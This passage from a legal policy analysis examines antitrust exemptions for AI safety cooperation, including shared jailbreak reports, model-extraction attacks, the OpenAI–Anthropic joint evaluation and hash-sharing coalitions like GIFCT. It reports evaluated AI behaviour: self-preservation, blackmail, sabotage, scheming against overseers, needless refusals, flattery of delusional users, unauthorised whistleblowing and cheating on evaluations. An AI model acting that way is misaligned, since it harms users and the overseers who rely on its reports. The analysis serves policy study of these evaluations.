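A statute on AI would need a narrower test than "national security", which would not by itself restrain these agreements much. In 2018 the United States cited national security to impose tariffs on steel from Canada, a military ally.

A named list of countries, like the one in the Schiff–Banks bill, is the easiest test to apply, and companies cannot add a European competitor to it. It works less well when a laboratory hides behind a shell company, as MiniMax did, and it omits criminals and countries that become hostile after Congress votes. It also does little to distinguish security concerns from commercial motives, because many of the developers' cheapest competitors are Chinese.

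The bill therefore adds a "significant threat" test. This should exclude a Chinese retailer that copies a model's ability to write product descriptions. But Anthropic says that copying general reasoning can give a model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If judges accepted this evidence in every case, copying almost any advanced ability would be a significant threat, and the test would exclude very little. Congress could require companies to show how the particular abilities a laboratory copied would help a hostile state.

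A third possibility is to require a government finding. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would require official assessments of extraction attacks and create a public list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Congress could allow joint refusals only against entities on such a list. The older Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements, but only after the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence and the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive agreement would not reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies.

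Officials would be too slow to approve each warning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Companies need to share technical signs of copying just as quickly. These exchanges restrict competition very little, so a named list with a threat test is a reasonable limit on them. Excluding a customer from every leading model does far more harm and can usually wait for a finding. In the meantime, each developer can close fraudulent accounts on its own.

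A finding can still be political, because a government in a trade dispute has its own reasons to accuse a foreign company. The administration accused Moonshot on the same day that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions over stolen technology in Chinese models. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish their evidence where possible, letting the company contest it and making each finding expire unless officials renew it.

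## Safeguards that prevent both catastrophic and ordinary harm

A dual-purpose safeguard prevents both catastrophic and ordinary harms. For example, the account checks that catch foreign copying of AI models also catch people who pay with stolen cards. Congress can cover one of these dangers and leave out the other, but a developer may use the same system against both. An exemption for catastrophes alone has to address dual-purpose safeguards, because companies often cannot share only the part that concerns a catastrophe.

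### Three safeguards and the harms they reach

An input classifier is a program that reads a user's request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier reads the answer. Each estimates whether the text breaks a set of rules and can block it. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote the rules in plain language and trained classifiers to apply them. They later trained the same kind of classifier with different rules to block dangerous questions about chemistry. A developer could use the same method with rules about suicide or insults to politicians.

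Classifiers make it fairly easy to separate one risk from another, because the rules determine what a classifier blocks. Two companies could share a training method but discuss only the rules on weapons.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests. The chemistry version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19 more refusals. A later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of live requests. Both figures are low, though they are not strictly comparable because the first is an increase and the second is a total. Rules on hateful speech would probably produce more mistakes, because people disagree much more about what counts as hateful than about what counts as a recipe for nerve gas.

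Shared reports of safeguard failures are harder to sort by type of risk. When a developer finds a flaw, it tells its rivals, who check their own models. Some flaws affect only one subject, such as a gap in the rules on one toxin, but others weaken a model's safeguards in general. Reporting these general flaws helps prevent both chemical attacks and unwanted pornography.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws of both kinds. Members' experts and lawyers spent the previous year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols while complying with antitrust law. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still asked for "clearer frameworks and protections".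 Both statements can be true, since companies may share some reports now and hold back others that worry their lawyers.

The Forum has also used its exchanges to prepare guidance on "dual-use prompts", which are questions about subjects such as biology that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The guidance covers only biological and cyber risks, but it includes documents on model outputs, which bring the members closer to agreeing on what their models will answer. If every member followed the same guidance and one model refused a virologist's question, the others would probably refuse it too.

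Developers can monitor accounts for patterns in a customer's requests over time, and use identity checks to connect an account to a real person or organisation. Together, these safeguards can reveal an attempt to build a weapon, copy a model or defraud pensioners. Identity checks also let a developer give a trusted laboratory more access, and age checks can keep children away from sexual content.

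The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists "potential threat actors" among the things members may share. Even if a developer shared only the names of customers it had suspended over weapons concerns, a rival that learned a name would be unlikely to keep serving that customer for other purposes. The warning would therefore also affect uses unrelated to the risk that justified it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested together

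In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external filters so that the other could test the model itself. They published the results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

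Much of Anthropic's work relied on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the results. OpenAI used its existing tests with few changes. Neither company limited the exercise to catastrophic risks, and the Schiff–Banks bill would cover only part of it:

| What the companies tested | Tester | Covered risk under the bill? |
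|---|---|---|
| Help with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic | Yes for the listed weapons, no for conventional attacks |
| Help with spyware and hacking | Anthropic | Only if the result is an "offensive cyber weapon" |
| Help with drugs, fraud and unethical financial advice | Anthropic | No |
| Flattery of users and support for delusions | Anthropic | No |
| Self-preservation, blackmail and hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Mostly, as loss of control |
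| Scheming against the people in charge | OpenAI | Mostly, as loss of control |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission | Anthropic | Arguably, as loss of control |
| Obeying system instructions when a user objects | OpenAI | Depends on the instruction |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | Depends on what the user wants |
| Invented facts | OpenAI | No |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | Not by itself |
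| Expressions of gratitude and spirituality | Anthropic | No |

One test often produced evidence about several of these subjects. Anthropic's auditor found models that would help plan a terrorist attack, and one that recommended risky investments to a 68-year-old retired widow to raise her adviser's fees. Anthropic separated the subjects afterwards by publishing one score for misuse in general and another for mass violence. Separating them beforehand would have been much harder, because part of the auditor's job was to find problems nobody had anticipated.

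The bill does not clearly cover tests for needless refusals. OpenAI's o3 model refused inappropriately in about 4% of Anthropic's extreme scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. These refusals were most common in harmless work on subjects such as cybersecurity. Developers need to count them to adjust the safeguards that prevent attacks, even though the counting itself does not prevent any. Congress could clarify that the covered work includes measuring a safeguard's mistakes.

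The two companies did this without an exemption, which weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents joint testing. But their exercise was unusually easy to defend because the models were already on the market and neither company agreed to withhold anything. Commercial rivalry caused a more obvious difficulty than antitrust law did. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

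Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers. Publication also raises fewer antitrust concerns than a private exchange, because customers and smaller competitors can see the materials too.

### Later attempts at testing across companies

OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the reported terms, each company could have tested the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, but could not have kept the data. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026),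 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed an account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's headline fits the second account better, though Ehsan relied on a summary of other people's reporting.

The reported terms did not limit the testing to particular harms, so the Schiff–Banks bill would have protected only some of it. The deal might have failed even with the bill in force. Ehsan suggests that companies avoid such arrangements because a rival's written warning would become evidence against a developer that released the model anyway. This is a guess about why the deal failed, but an antitrust exemption would not change a developer's liability to injured users.

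An independent tester can compare models without any agreement between their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a start-up, published results from a tracker with 17 indicators. One indicator measures how often a model cheats to get a high score without doing the assigned task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another indicator measures ideological bias, and Gray Swan separately tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. As with AILuminate, testing a broad range of topics does little harm to competition.

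### A worked example: 1,000 failure reports

The Forum has not published a breakdown of its members' reports by type of harm, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose several developers exchange 1,000 reports of safeguard failures in a year. Of these, 300 concern only weapons, 500 describe flaws that would let users get an answer to any forbidden request, and 200 concern only sexual or self-harm content. The exemption covers weapons but not sexual or self-harm content.

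Under the bill's exclusive-purpose test, only an insubstantial part of an action may serve other purposes. If a court examined each report separately, the 300 weapons reports would pass and the 200 on sexual or self-harm content would fail. The 500 general reports would pass if the companies shared them because of weapons risks and the other benefits were side effects. They might fail if an e-mail showed that the companies also wanted to keep sexual content off their services.

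The court might instead treat the year's exchange as a single action. The companies could then lose protection for all 1,000 reports, because a fifth of them would have no covered purpose, and that share is hard to call insubstantial. The U.S. Senate text does not specify whether "the relevant action" means one report or the whole programme.

Even under a primary-purpose test, which would require a company to show only that weapons were its main concern, the 500 general reports would still be in doubt. Suppose that for every person who would use one of these flaws to build a weapon, 99 would use it to obtain sexual content. The main purpose would be preventing sexual content if the court counted uses, but preventing weapons if it weighed seriousness. A court that considered the exchange as a whole would protect all of it if it found that 800 reports were mainly about weapons, and none of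 it if it found that only 300 were.

Congress could avoid this uncertainty with an incidental-benefit clause that lets companies keep the exemption for work against a covered risk even if it also prevents other harms. The clause would protect the 300 weapons reports and the 500 general ones. It would be easiest to apply if protection depended on which safeguards a flaw affects, because engineers can test that more reliably than a judge can infer a motive.

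| Rule | Each report judged separately | Whole exchange judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | 300 qualify, 500 are doubtful | Probably none qualify |
| Primary purpose | 300 qualify, 500 are doubtful | All or none qualify |
| Incidental-benefit clause | 800 qualify | 800 qualify only if the companies exchange the other 200 separately |

The 200 reports outside the exemption would probably pass ordinary antitrust review, as warnings about fraud would. But according to the guide from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, companies are liable for "coordination on actions outside of covered AI security risks". That overstates the law, because a plaintiff would still have to prove a violation. It could also lead a cautious lawyer to stop a legal exchange.

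### Ways to draft around the overlap

Companies could separate covered material from everything else before sharing it. This is possible for classifier rules, test scores and reports about a single subject, but not for the 500 general reports, each of which describes one flaw with many possible uses. Sorting would also delay urgent warnings.

If protection depended on the risk that prompted each exchange, a report of a general flaw would be protected if a biosecurity team found the flaw but not if a child-safety team did. Companies would soon start sending every report through the biosecurity team. The rule would also be hard to apply to something like the 2025 evaluation, which no single risk prompted.

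Congress could restrict how recipients use the information, as the bill does by limiting them to covered purposes. This limit is sensible for customer names and confidential test results, which a company can keep from its sales staff, but it makes little sense for repairs. A developer that fixed a general flaw only for questions about weapons would knowingly leave children exposed to the same flaw. A better restriction would bar recipients from using the information for pricing, marketing or product strategy but allow any protective use.

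The 2015 cybersecurity act protects exchanges made for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning the protection of computer systems and data from threats and vulnerabilities. A company that warns others of a flaw does not have to show whether intruders would use it to steal military secrets or credit card numbers. An AI statute could follow this precedent and protect exchanges about any flaw in a safeguard against a covered risk, whatever else a user might do with the flaw.

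Congress should be reluctant to apply this approach to agreements that restrict products. If developers could jointly delay a model because it had a general flaw, they could justify almost any delay, since nearly every model has such flaws.

### The case for covering self-harm

Congress could also name some ordinary harms in the list. Self-harm is a strong candidate because people may already have died. On 26 August 2025, the day before OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint evaluation, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had facilitated his self-harm, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance*.

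The joint evaluation suggests why cooperation could help. In simulated conversations, models from both companies sometimes encouraged users who seemed to be delusional. The models generally disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became more encouraging after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. A chatbot's responses to a suicidal user could deteriorate in the same gradual way, though these conversations did not test self-harm. A developer that tested only short conversations might miss the problem until a rival described it.

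Developers may have a commercial reason to do too little about chatbots that agree too readily with users. Many users like this behavior, so a company that reduces it could lose customers to one that does not. If companies shared test methods and evidence of harm, each would find the problem harder to overlook but would still decide for itself how to respond.

Self-harm is also easier to define than bias. Hardly anyone believes that a chatbot should coach a teenager through a suicide, whereas people disagree about what fairness requires. If 120 of the 200 excluded reports in the example concerned self-harm, naming it in the statute would raise the number of protected reports from 800 to 920. "Child safety" would be riskier to add, because it could mean anything from child-abuse imagery, which is already illegal, to any material that some parents dislike. A statute that included it would need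 to name specific dangers, such as sexual exploitation.

Existing law already allows most warnings about weapons, but the bill covers them because lawyers remain cautious. The same reasoning answers the objection that most warnings about self-harm are already allowed. A more serious objection is that developers might agree on how a chatbot should respond. Without an agreement, they may disagree about whether it should alert a parent or the police, or whether it should discuss assisted dying with an adult in a state where that is legal. A user who finds one chatbot unhelpful can then try another, but that won't help if the developers have all agreed on the same answer.

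The bill uses one list of risks for both its information clause and its delay clause. If Congress added self-harm to that list, developers could share warnings, but they could also agree on limits to what their models say about suicide. Congress could get most of the benefit by adding self-harm to the information clause alone.

### How a catastrophic label could cover general content rules

Any clause that protects incidental benefits could also protect measures that are not really incidental. Suppose the leading developers build a shared classifier to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, then add rules about hateful speech. The extra rules would be easy to add because the classifier already screens every request, and the companies could describe them as a side benefit of a weapons safeguard.

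This could happen without bad faith, because developers already group very different harms together. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's misuse tests, which covered bombs and terrorism, broadly matched its own work on "disallowed content, such as hate speech or illicit advice". An engineer can reasonably think of all this as one job, but an agreement about bomb-making instructions affects competition very differently from an agreement about offensive opinions.

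A new industry body could make the distinction more important. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards organisation without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. But a federal regulator oversees FINRA and reviews its rules. If the new body certified weapons safeguards and also graded models on offensive speech, and large customers bought only certified models, smaller developers would have to accept the founders' views on both subjects.

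Congress could reduce this danger with a clause that protects an additional restriction only if the safeguard would work less well against the covered risk without it. A weapons classifier does not need a rule about insults, so the clause would not protect an agreement to add one. Repairing a general flaw only for weapons would leave the model defective, so the clause would protect sharing the full repair. Identity checks would qualify only in part, because developers might justify a common check on customers who want detailed help with dangerous viruses but not on those who want help with a poem.

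## Shared databases of child-abuse and terrorist material

Internet companies began to share fingerprints of child-abuse images in 2009, and several years later they used much the same method against terrorist material. The work on child-abuse images has stayed close to a category that criminal law defines, but the work on terrorism started from a UN list of terrorist groups and has expanded well beyond it. A weapons classifier that gradually acquired rules about hateful speech would expand in a similar way. Neither coalition of companies appears to have faced a case under the Sherman Act, so they are a good test of how far companies can cooperate on content without an antitrust exemption.

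### How a hash finds a copy

A hash is a string of numbers that a program calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it is little use for finding pictures that people have cropped or compressed. Companies that search for abuse images therefore prefer perceptual hashes, which barely change if the altered picture looks almost the same as the original. PDQ, a system that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks an image, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and reduces the pattern to 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places. If two hashes differ in about 30 places or fewer, the program treats the pictures as copies.

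Companies can exchange hashes without exchanging the pictures, which matters when possessing the picture is a crime. A hash reveals very little about the original, but in 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye recovered blurred versions of images from their hashes.

When a user uploads a file, the platform calculates its hash and compares it with a shared list. If the hash matches, the platform may block the upload immediately or send the file to a human reviewer, who can remove it and close the account. If the file shows child abuse, an American company must also report it. Matching works only for material that somebody has already found and listed, so it misses new photographs and newly generated AI images.

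### Child-abuse images

Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, the best-known system for matching child-abuse images, in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020). Two non-profits, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, keep lists of hashes that companies can search for.

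PhotoDNA is still the most common detection tool among members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety. In 2025, 37 members reported using it, 21 used a product from the non-profit Thorn, 13 used PDQ and 17 had their own systems. Many used several. The companies share information about what to look for but have not agreed on a single supplier, so makers of detection software still compete.

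Federal law defines the prohibited material as any visual depiction of a person under 18 engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and it lists the kinds of conduct. It forbids anyone to make, distribute or knowingly possess such material. A platform that learns of an apparent violation must report it to the National Center, but it has no duty to search for violations. The National Center received about 20.5 million reports in 2024. It may give platforms hashes from earlier reports. Platforms don't have to use the hashes, and those that do may use them only to stop the sexual exploitation of children. Congress has barred most civil suits over how a platform performs its reporting duties, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct. That protection does not mention antitrust, and it does not clearly extend to everything companies tell one another directly.

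Even a clear definition does not prevent mistakes. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. Because of this one listing, British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia, as Douek recounts.

The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, announced in November 2023, covers more than known images. It deals with people who approach a child on one service and continue the abuse on another. A company that detects abuse acts on its own service and can then share a signal, such as an account name, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. The Coalition's examples of such behaviour include repeated unsolicited contact with minors, attempts to move a conversation to another service, and extortion. Banks and payment firms can receive signals but cannot contribute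 them.

By the time of the Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024*, companies had shared more than a million signals through Lantern, and they had acted against 100,000 accounts in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* says the programme contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions. The account and enforcement figures are not directly comparable, because an enforcement action may concern a single file, and neither figure measures how many of the suspicions were correct.

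Much of what Lantern carries is not illegal in itself. For example, an adult who asks a teenager to continue a chat on another app may be a predator, but may also be a football coach. The law draws a clear line around abuse images but not around many of Lantern's signals, so Lantern relies more on procedure. A company must pass a compliance review and sign a legal agreement before joining, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025). BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effect on human rights, found that participants were expected to review each signal by hand and establish a breach of their own policies before acting.

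### Terrorist material and the growth of its definition

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. They had hesitated because people disagree far more about what counts as terrorist speech than about what counts as child abuse. They changed their minds after attacks in Paris and Brussels, when European legislators threatened to regulate them.

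The founders limited the disagreement by agreeing to share hashes only of images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list for links to Al-Qaida or the Islamic State. Companies did not have to decide who was a terrorist and could not add groups they merely disliked. But the list did not include the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread much faster than moderators could remove them, and the members widened their rules.

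| Date | What members could add to the database |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Images and videos from groups on the UN list |
| From 2019 | Recordings that attackers made of their own violence, whether or not they belonged to a listed group |
| After a review in 2021 | Attackers' manifestos and publications carrying a terrorist group's branding |
| By the end of 2025 | Content that meets GIFCT's own behavioural criteria, such as glorifying a terrorist act or giving instructions |

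Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* notes that GIFCT added web addresses leading to terrorist content to the database along with the manifestos. Each addition was reasonable at the time, but over eight years the additions replaced a list written by governments with criteria that GIFCT writes after consulting its members and outside experts. The category now includes violence unconnected to any organised group. In 2023, for instance, GIFCT enabled members to share hashes of the video a gunman had broadcast of his bank shooting in Louisville.

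The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Many are variants of the same material, so the hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 are images. Recordings from particular attacks account for only 13% of the hashes. About 92% of the hashes have a behavioural label. Three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 6% are for recruitment and instruction, and 2% are for credible threats of an imminent attack.

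Much of this material is probably lawful in the United States. Working for a designated terrorist organisation is a crime, but the Supreme Court accepted in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the law does not cover people who independently praise such a group. New Zealand has jailed people for sharing the Christchurch video, but an American can generally possess it legally. The companies in GIFCT have therefore long practised a limited form of content coordination, the fourth of the five candidate scopes.

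GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox, Snap, GitHub, SoundCloud and the small platform 4D Hype joined that year, and X left. GIFCT says X wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility* relayed a newspaper report that other members had earlier objected to Hamas content on X and to the company's seat on the board. X's departure is some evidence against calling GIFCT a cartel, since a founder could leave and set its own rules. GIFCT used its emergency procedure as recently as July 2026, after an attack in Schongau, Germany.

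### Douek's criticism and GIFCT's replies

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, calls such arrangements "content cartels", meaning agreements among platforms to remove content or people without adequate oversight. But she thinks cooperation is sometimes necessary. Her example is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man in Poland ran. Islamic State supporters were using it, and he could not read Arabic. He might have had to block Arabic altogether, but joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find the propaganda.

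Douek's first complaint is about accountability. When she wrote in 2020, nobody outside the consortium could see what was in the database or who had added it, and no independent body audited it. If one platform wrongly lists a file, others are more likely to remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn where the decision came from. Such mistakes are likely because journalists and human rights investigators use the same footage as propagandists. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria's war. YouTube made those decisions itself, but a shared list could lead other platforms to repeat them.

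Douek also argues that a joint announcement makes a decision look more careful than it was. After Christchurch, GIFCT's members reported adding more than 800 hashes to the database. Outsiders could not tell whether the hashes identified copies of the attack video or news reports about it, or what share of the copies the members had caught.

Finally, she describes how success against child-abuse material became an argument for cooperation on terrorism, then foreign propaganda, then deepfakes and hate speech. A Stanford report on election interference proposed that Congress create antitrust safe harbors so that platforms could share information about disinformation and ban it together. The report also called for outside oversight, which the existing coalitions lacked.

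GIFCT's main reply is that members decide for themselves. Adding a hash does not remove anything from another company's service. A member that finds a match reviews the file and applies its own policy, and some members do not use the database at all. GIFCT lists 23 services that use it or are preparing to, and neither Anthropic nor TikTok is among them.

GIFCT now publishes its criteria and the figures above. It also asked a terrorism research consortium to review the database's criteria and promised to implement the recommendations during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. These steps answer part of the criticism, but published totals don't help a journalist find out whether her video is in the database. Members also do little to check one another's work. They had left feedback on about 2% of the hashes, nearly all of it in agreement. An error rate of 1% among the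 distinct items would mean about 4,000 mistakes.

The companies' decisions are also less independent than the reply suggests. To join, a company must have a public policy against terrorism or violent extremism, so members have agreed to have a rule, though each writes its own. New members need approval from a board that includes Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, three of the founders. Reviewers at several companies may also reach the same conclusion because they rely on the same signal. BSR warned that if one company shares an unsubstantiated suspicion through Lantern and several others close the person's accounts, that person has to appeal to each company in turn.

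### Why there has been no major antitrust case

The nearest thing to a challenge came in February 2022, when three adult performers who promoted their work on Instagram sued Meta and the companies behind the subscription site OnlyFans. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who worked with its competitors on Meta's list of dangerous individuals and organisations, and that GIFCT's database had then spread the false label to other platforms. They sued under state law for unfair competition and interference with contracts, not under the Sherman Act, and GIFCT was not a defendant.

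The judge allowed the case to proceed. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (2022), he found the allegations plausible, including the alleged harm to competition among adult sites. He also rejected Meta's argument that the First Amendment protected its choices about what to remove, because the Supreme Court has held that the amendment does not protect anticompetitive conduct. The court dismissed the OnlyFans companies in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and in September 2024 it ruled for Meta without a trial. ClassAction.org's page on the suit, *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans 'Blacklisted'*, quotes the judge's finding that the performers had "failed to find any proof". He also criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" of its list.

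The lawsuit failed for lack of evidence, so it does not prove that anyone misused the database, but it shows that a court will not accept a counterterrorism label as a complete defence when the plaintiff alleges a commercial motive. Nobody has brought a larger case, for which there are several possible reasons.

The illegality of child-abuse images does much to explain why shared databases of them have avoided antitrust cases. Companies have no lawful market in these images to restrain, and a seller could hardly sue for lost profits. Illegality alone is not a defence, as the 1941 dress designers' case showed, but those designers were cutting off shops that also sold legitimate clothes, whereas removing an abuse image does not affect lawful products. Illegality does not explain why GIFCT has also avoided an antitrust case, because much of its material is lawful.

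Public support may explain why government enforcers have left both coalitions alone. It would not stop a private plaintiff.

Private plaintiffs can recover damages under federal antitrust law only for an injury to their business or property. Most people who lose a video or an account were neither paying for the service nor earning money from it. The adult performers fit this explanation, because they depended on social media for customers and did sue. X also sued over GARM's advertising standards after losing advertising revenue.

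Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also makes these suits less attractive, because it protects platforms from many claims over users' content, including some claims about removing it in good faith. That protection is limited where a company blocks a competitor. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court let a maker of security software sue a rival whose program blocked its products. The judge in the performers' case extended this reasoning to Meta. Goldman, in *Facebook Can’t Shake Lawsuit Over OnlyFans Bribery Allegations*, criticised the extension because the performers did not compete with Meta and the allegation was that employees had misused an ordinary tool.

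If somebody with provable losses brought a Sherman Act case, the most useful defence would probably be that the companies shared signals but made separate decisions. The cement makers won on similar facts in 1925. The defence would be much weaker if the evidence showed that every member automatically removed each listed file, or that members complained when one of them left a file up. The main reason few people sue seems to be that the sharing harms no paying customers, while the main reason a suit would be hard to win is that the companies decide separately. Courts have not fully tested either explanation.

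### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers can already use hash lists to check images that users upload for editing and to search their training data. In 2023, Stanford researchers used PhotoDNA and other methods to search LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. They confirmed more than 1,000 instances of child-abuse material. When one company finds such an image and shares its hash, other companies can remove the image from their own data without any agreement about what they sell.

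Generated images are harder to match because each one is new. The National Center counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For these images, developers need to exchange descriptions of prompts, methods of evading safeguards and signs of repeat offenders, so the sharing resembles Lantern more than PhotoDNA. In April 2024 a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Stability AI adopted common principles drafted by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. One principle is to release models only after evaluating them for child safety. This is a shared condition on releasing a product, though each company does its own evaluation and decides whether the result is good enough.

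Joint testing also faces an obstacle in criminal law. The most obvious way to learn whether a model can produce child-abuse images is to ask it for some, but the tester may commit a crime by making them. Federal law has traditionally had no general exception for such testing, and an antitrust exemption would not create one. Developers would still have to rely on indirect tests, such as checking whether a model can combine lawful adult content with lawful pictures of children.

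Criminal law is also less certain for generated images than for photographs. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexually explicit images that only appeared to show minors, because producing them harmed no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on computer images that are indistinguishable from a real minor, and a separate ban on obscene depictions of minors, including drawings. Sexually explicit images made by altering a picture of an identifiable child are also illegal. But in 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on an old precedent about obscenity in the home to dismiss a charge against a man for privately possessing obscene generated images. The government appealed.

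These doubts concern the edges of the category, and courts and Congress will settle them rather than companies. Child-abuse imagery is therefore a good candidate for its own line in an exemption, provided that the line refers to the federal criminal definition. Preventing such images would then no longer count as an outside purpose when developers share a general jailbreak. The benefit would be modest, since companies have exchanged hashes for more than 15 years without an exemption. It would be greater for signals like Lantern's, which identify people and often concern conduct that is only suspicious, so the line should cover the exchange of signals but leave each company to decide what to do about an account.

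The line would be riskier in a clause that allows joint delays, like the one in the Schiff–Banks bill. Almost any image generator can produce something illegal if its safeguards fail. Developers could cite that risk to jointly hold back a tool whose other uses are nearly all lawful, leaving a photographer or an advertising agency with no alternative supplier. Each developer already has a strong reason to delay a dangerous tool on its own, because it may face prosecution or lawsuits if it knowingly releases one.

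Terrorist material should not get a similar line. The Schiff–Banks bill already covers its most dangerous part, help with the listed weapons. Most of the rest is glorification, and people's views of it change over time. Nelson Mandela's African National Congress was on American terrorism watch lists until 2008. If chatbots had existed in the 1980s and the leading developers had agreed on what they could say in favour of the ANC, a user who disagreed would have had no other chatbot to switch to.

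## The 1990 antitrust exemption for television violence guidelines

The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave the American television industry a three-year antitrust exemption to write joint guidelines on violence. Violent drama is legal, so the Act is the closest precedent for an AI exemption that covers lawful but harmful content, the fourth candidate scope.

### The broadcasters' code and the 1982 case

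The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade association, had run a television code since 1952. Among other things, the code limited violence and sex to what the plot required. By 1978, more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing. A station that broke the rules could lose the right to display the NAB's seal of good practice.

The Justice Department's 1979 suit was about advertising, not violence. It challenged limits on commercial minutes per hour, limits on interruptions, and a ban on promoting two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, Judge Greene (1982) held the ban illegal per se. It forced a company with two products to promote to buy a full minute when it might have wanted only 30 seconds, and on a popular programme the extra time could cost well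 over $100,000. He left the other rules for trial because the number of minutes in an hour is fixed and the code might not have affected the price of airtime.

The NAB argued that its code was voluntary. Greene replied that competitors who fix prices or manipulate supply usually do so voluntarily, and that the NAB had ways to enforce this code anyway. One NAB official had said that the power to threaten stations with expulsion "has its own inhibiting value". The NAB also argued that the public needed protection from too many commercials. Greene rejected this, citing the engineers' case, and said that only Congress could make such an exception.

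The parties settled before trial, and the NAB gave up all three sets of rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) noted that the settlement would not affect the code's rules on many other subjects, but the NAB abandoned the whole code in 1983. Broadcasters had some reason to worry about rules on violence, since the judge had rejected the two defences they would have used for them. But he had condemned a rule that raised the price of advertising, and a rule against gore has no obvious effect on prices.

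### How the exemption became law

In *Reducing Violence on Television* (Simon, 1989), Paul Simon, a Democratic senator from Illinois, recalls switching on a motel television one night and seeing an actor being sawn in half with a chainsaw. He wondered what the scene would do to a ten-year-old. According to *The Television Violence Act of 1990* (Schlegel, 1993), when Simon raised the subject with the industry, its representatives told him that antitrust law prevented them from agreeing on standards. He proposed an antitrust exemption that would allow them to do so.

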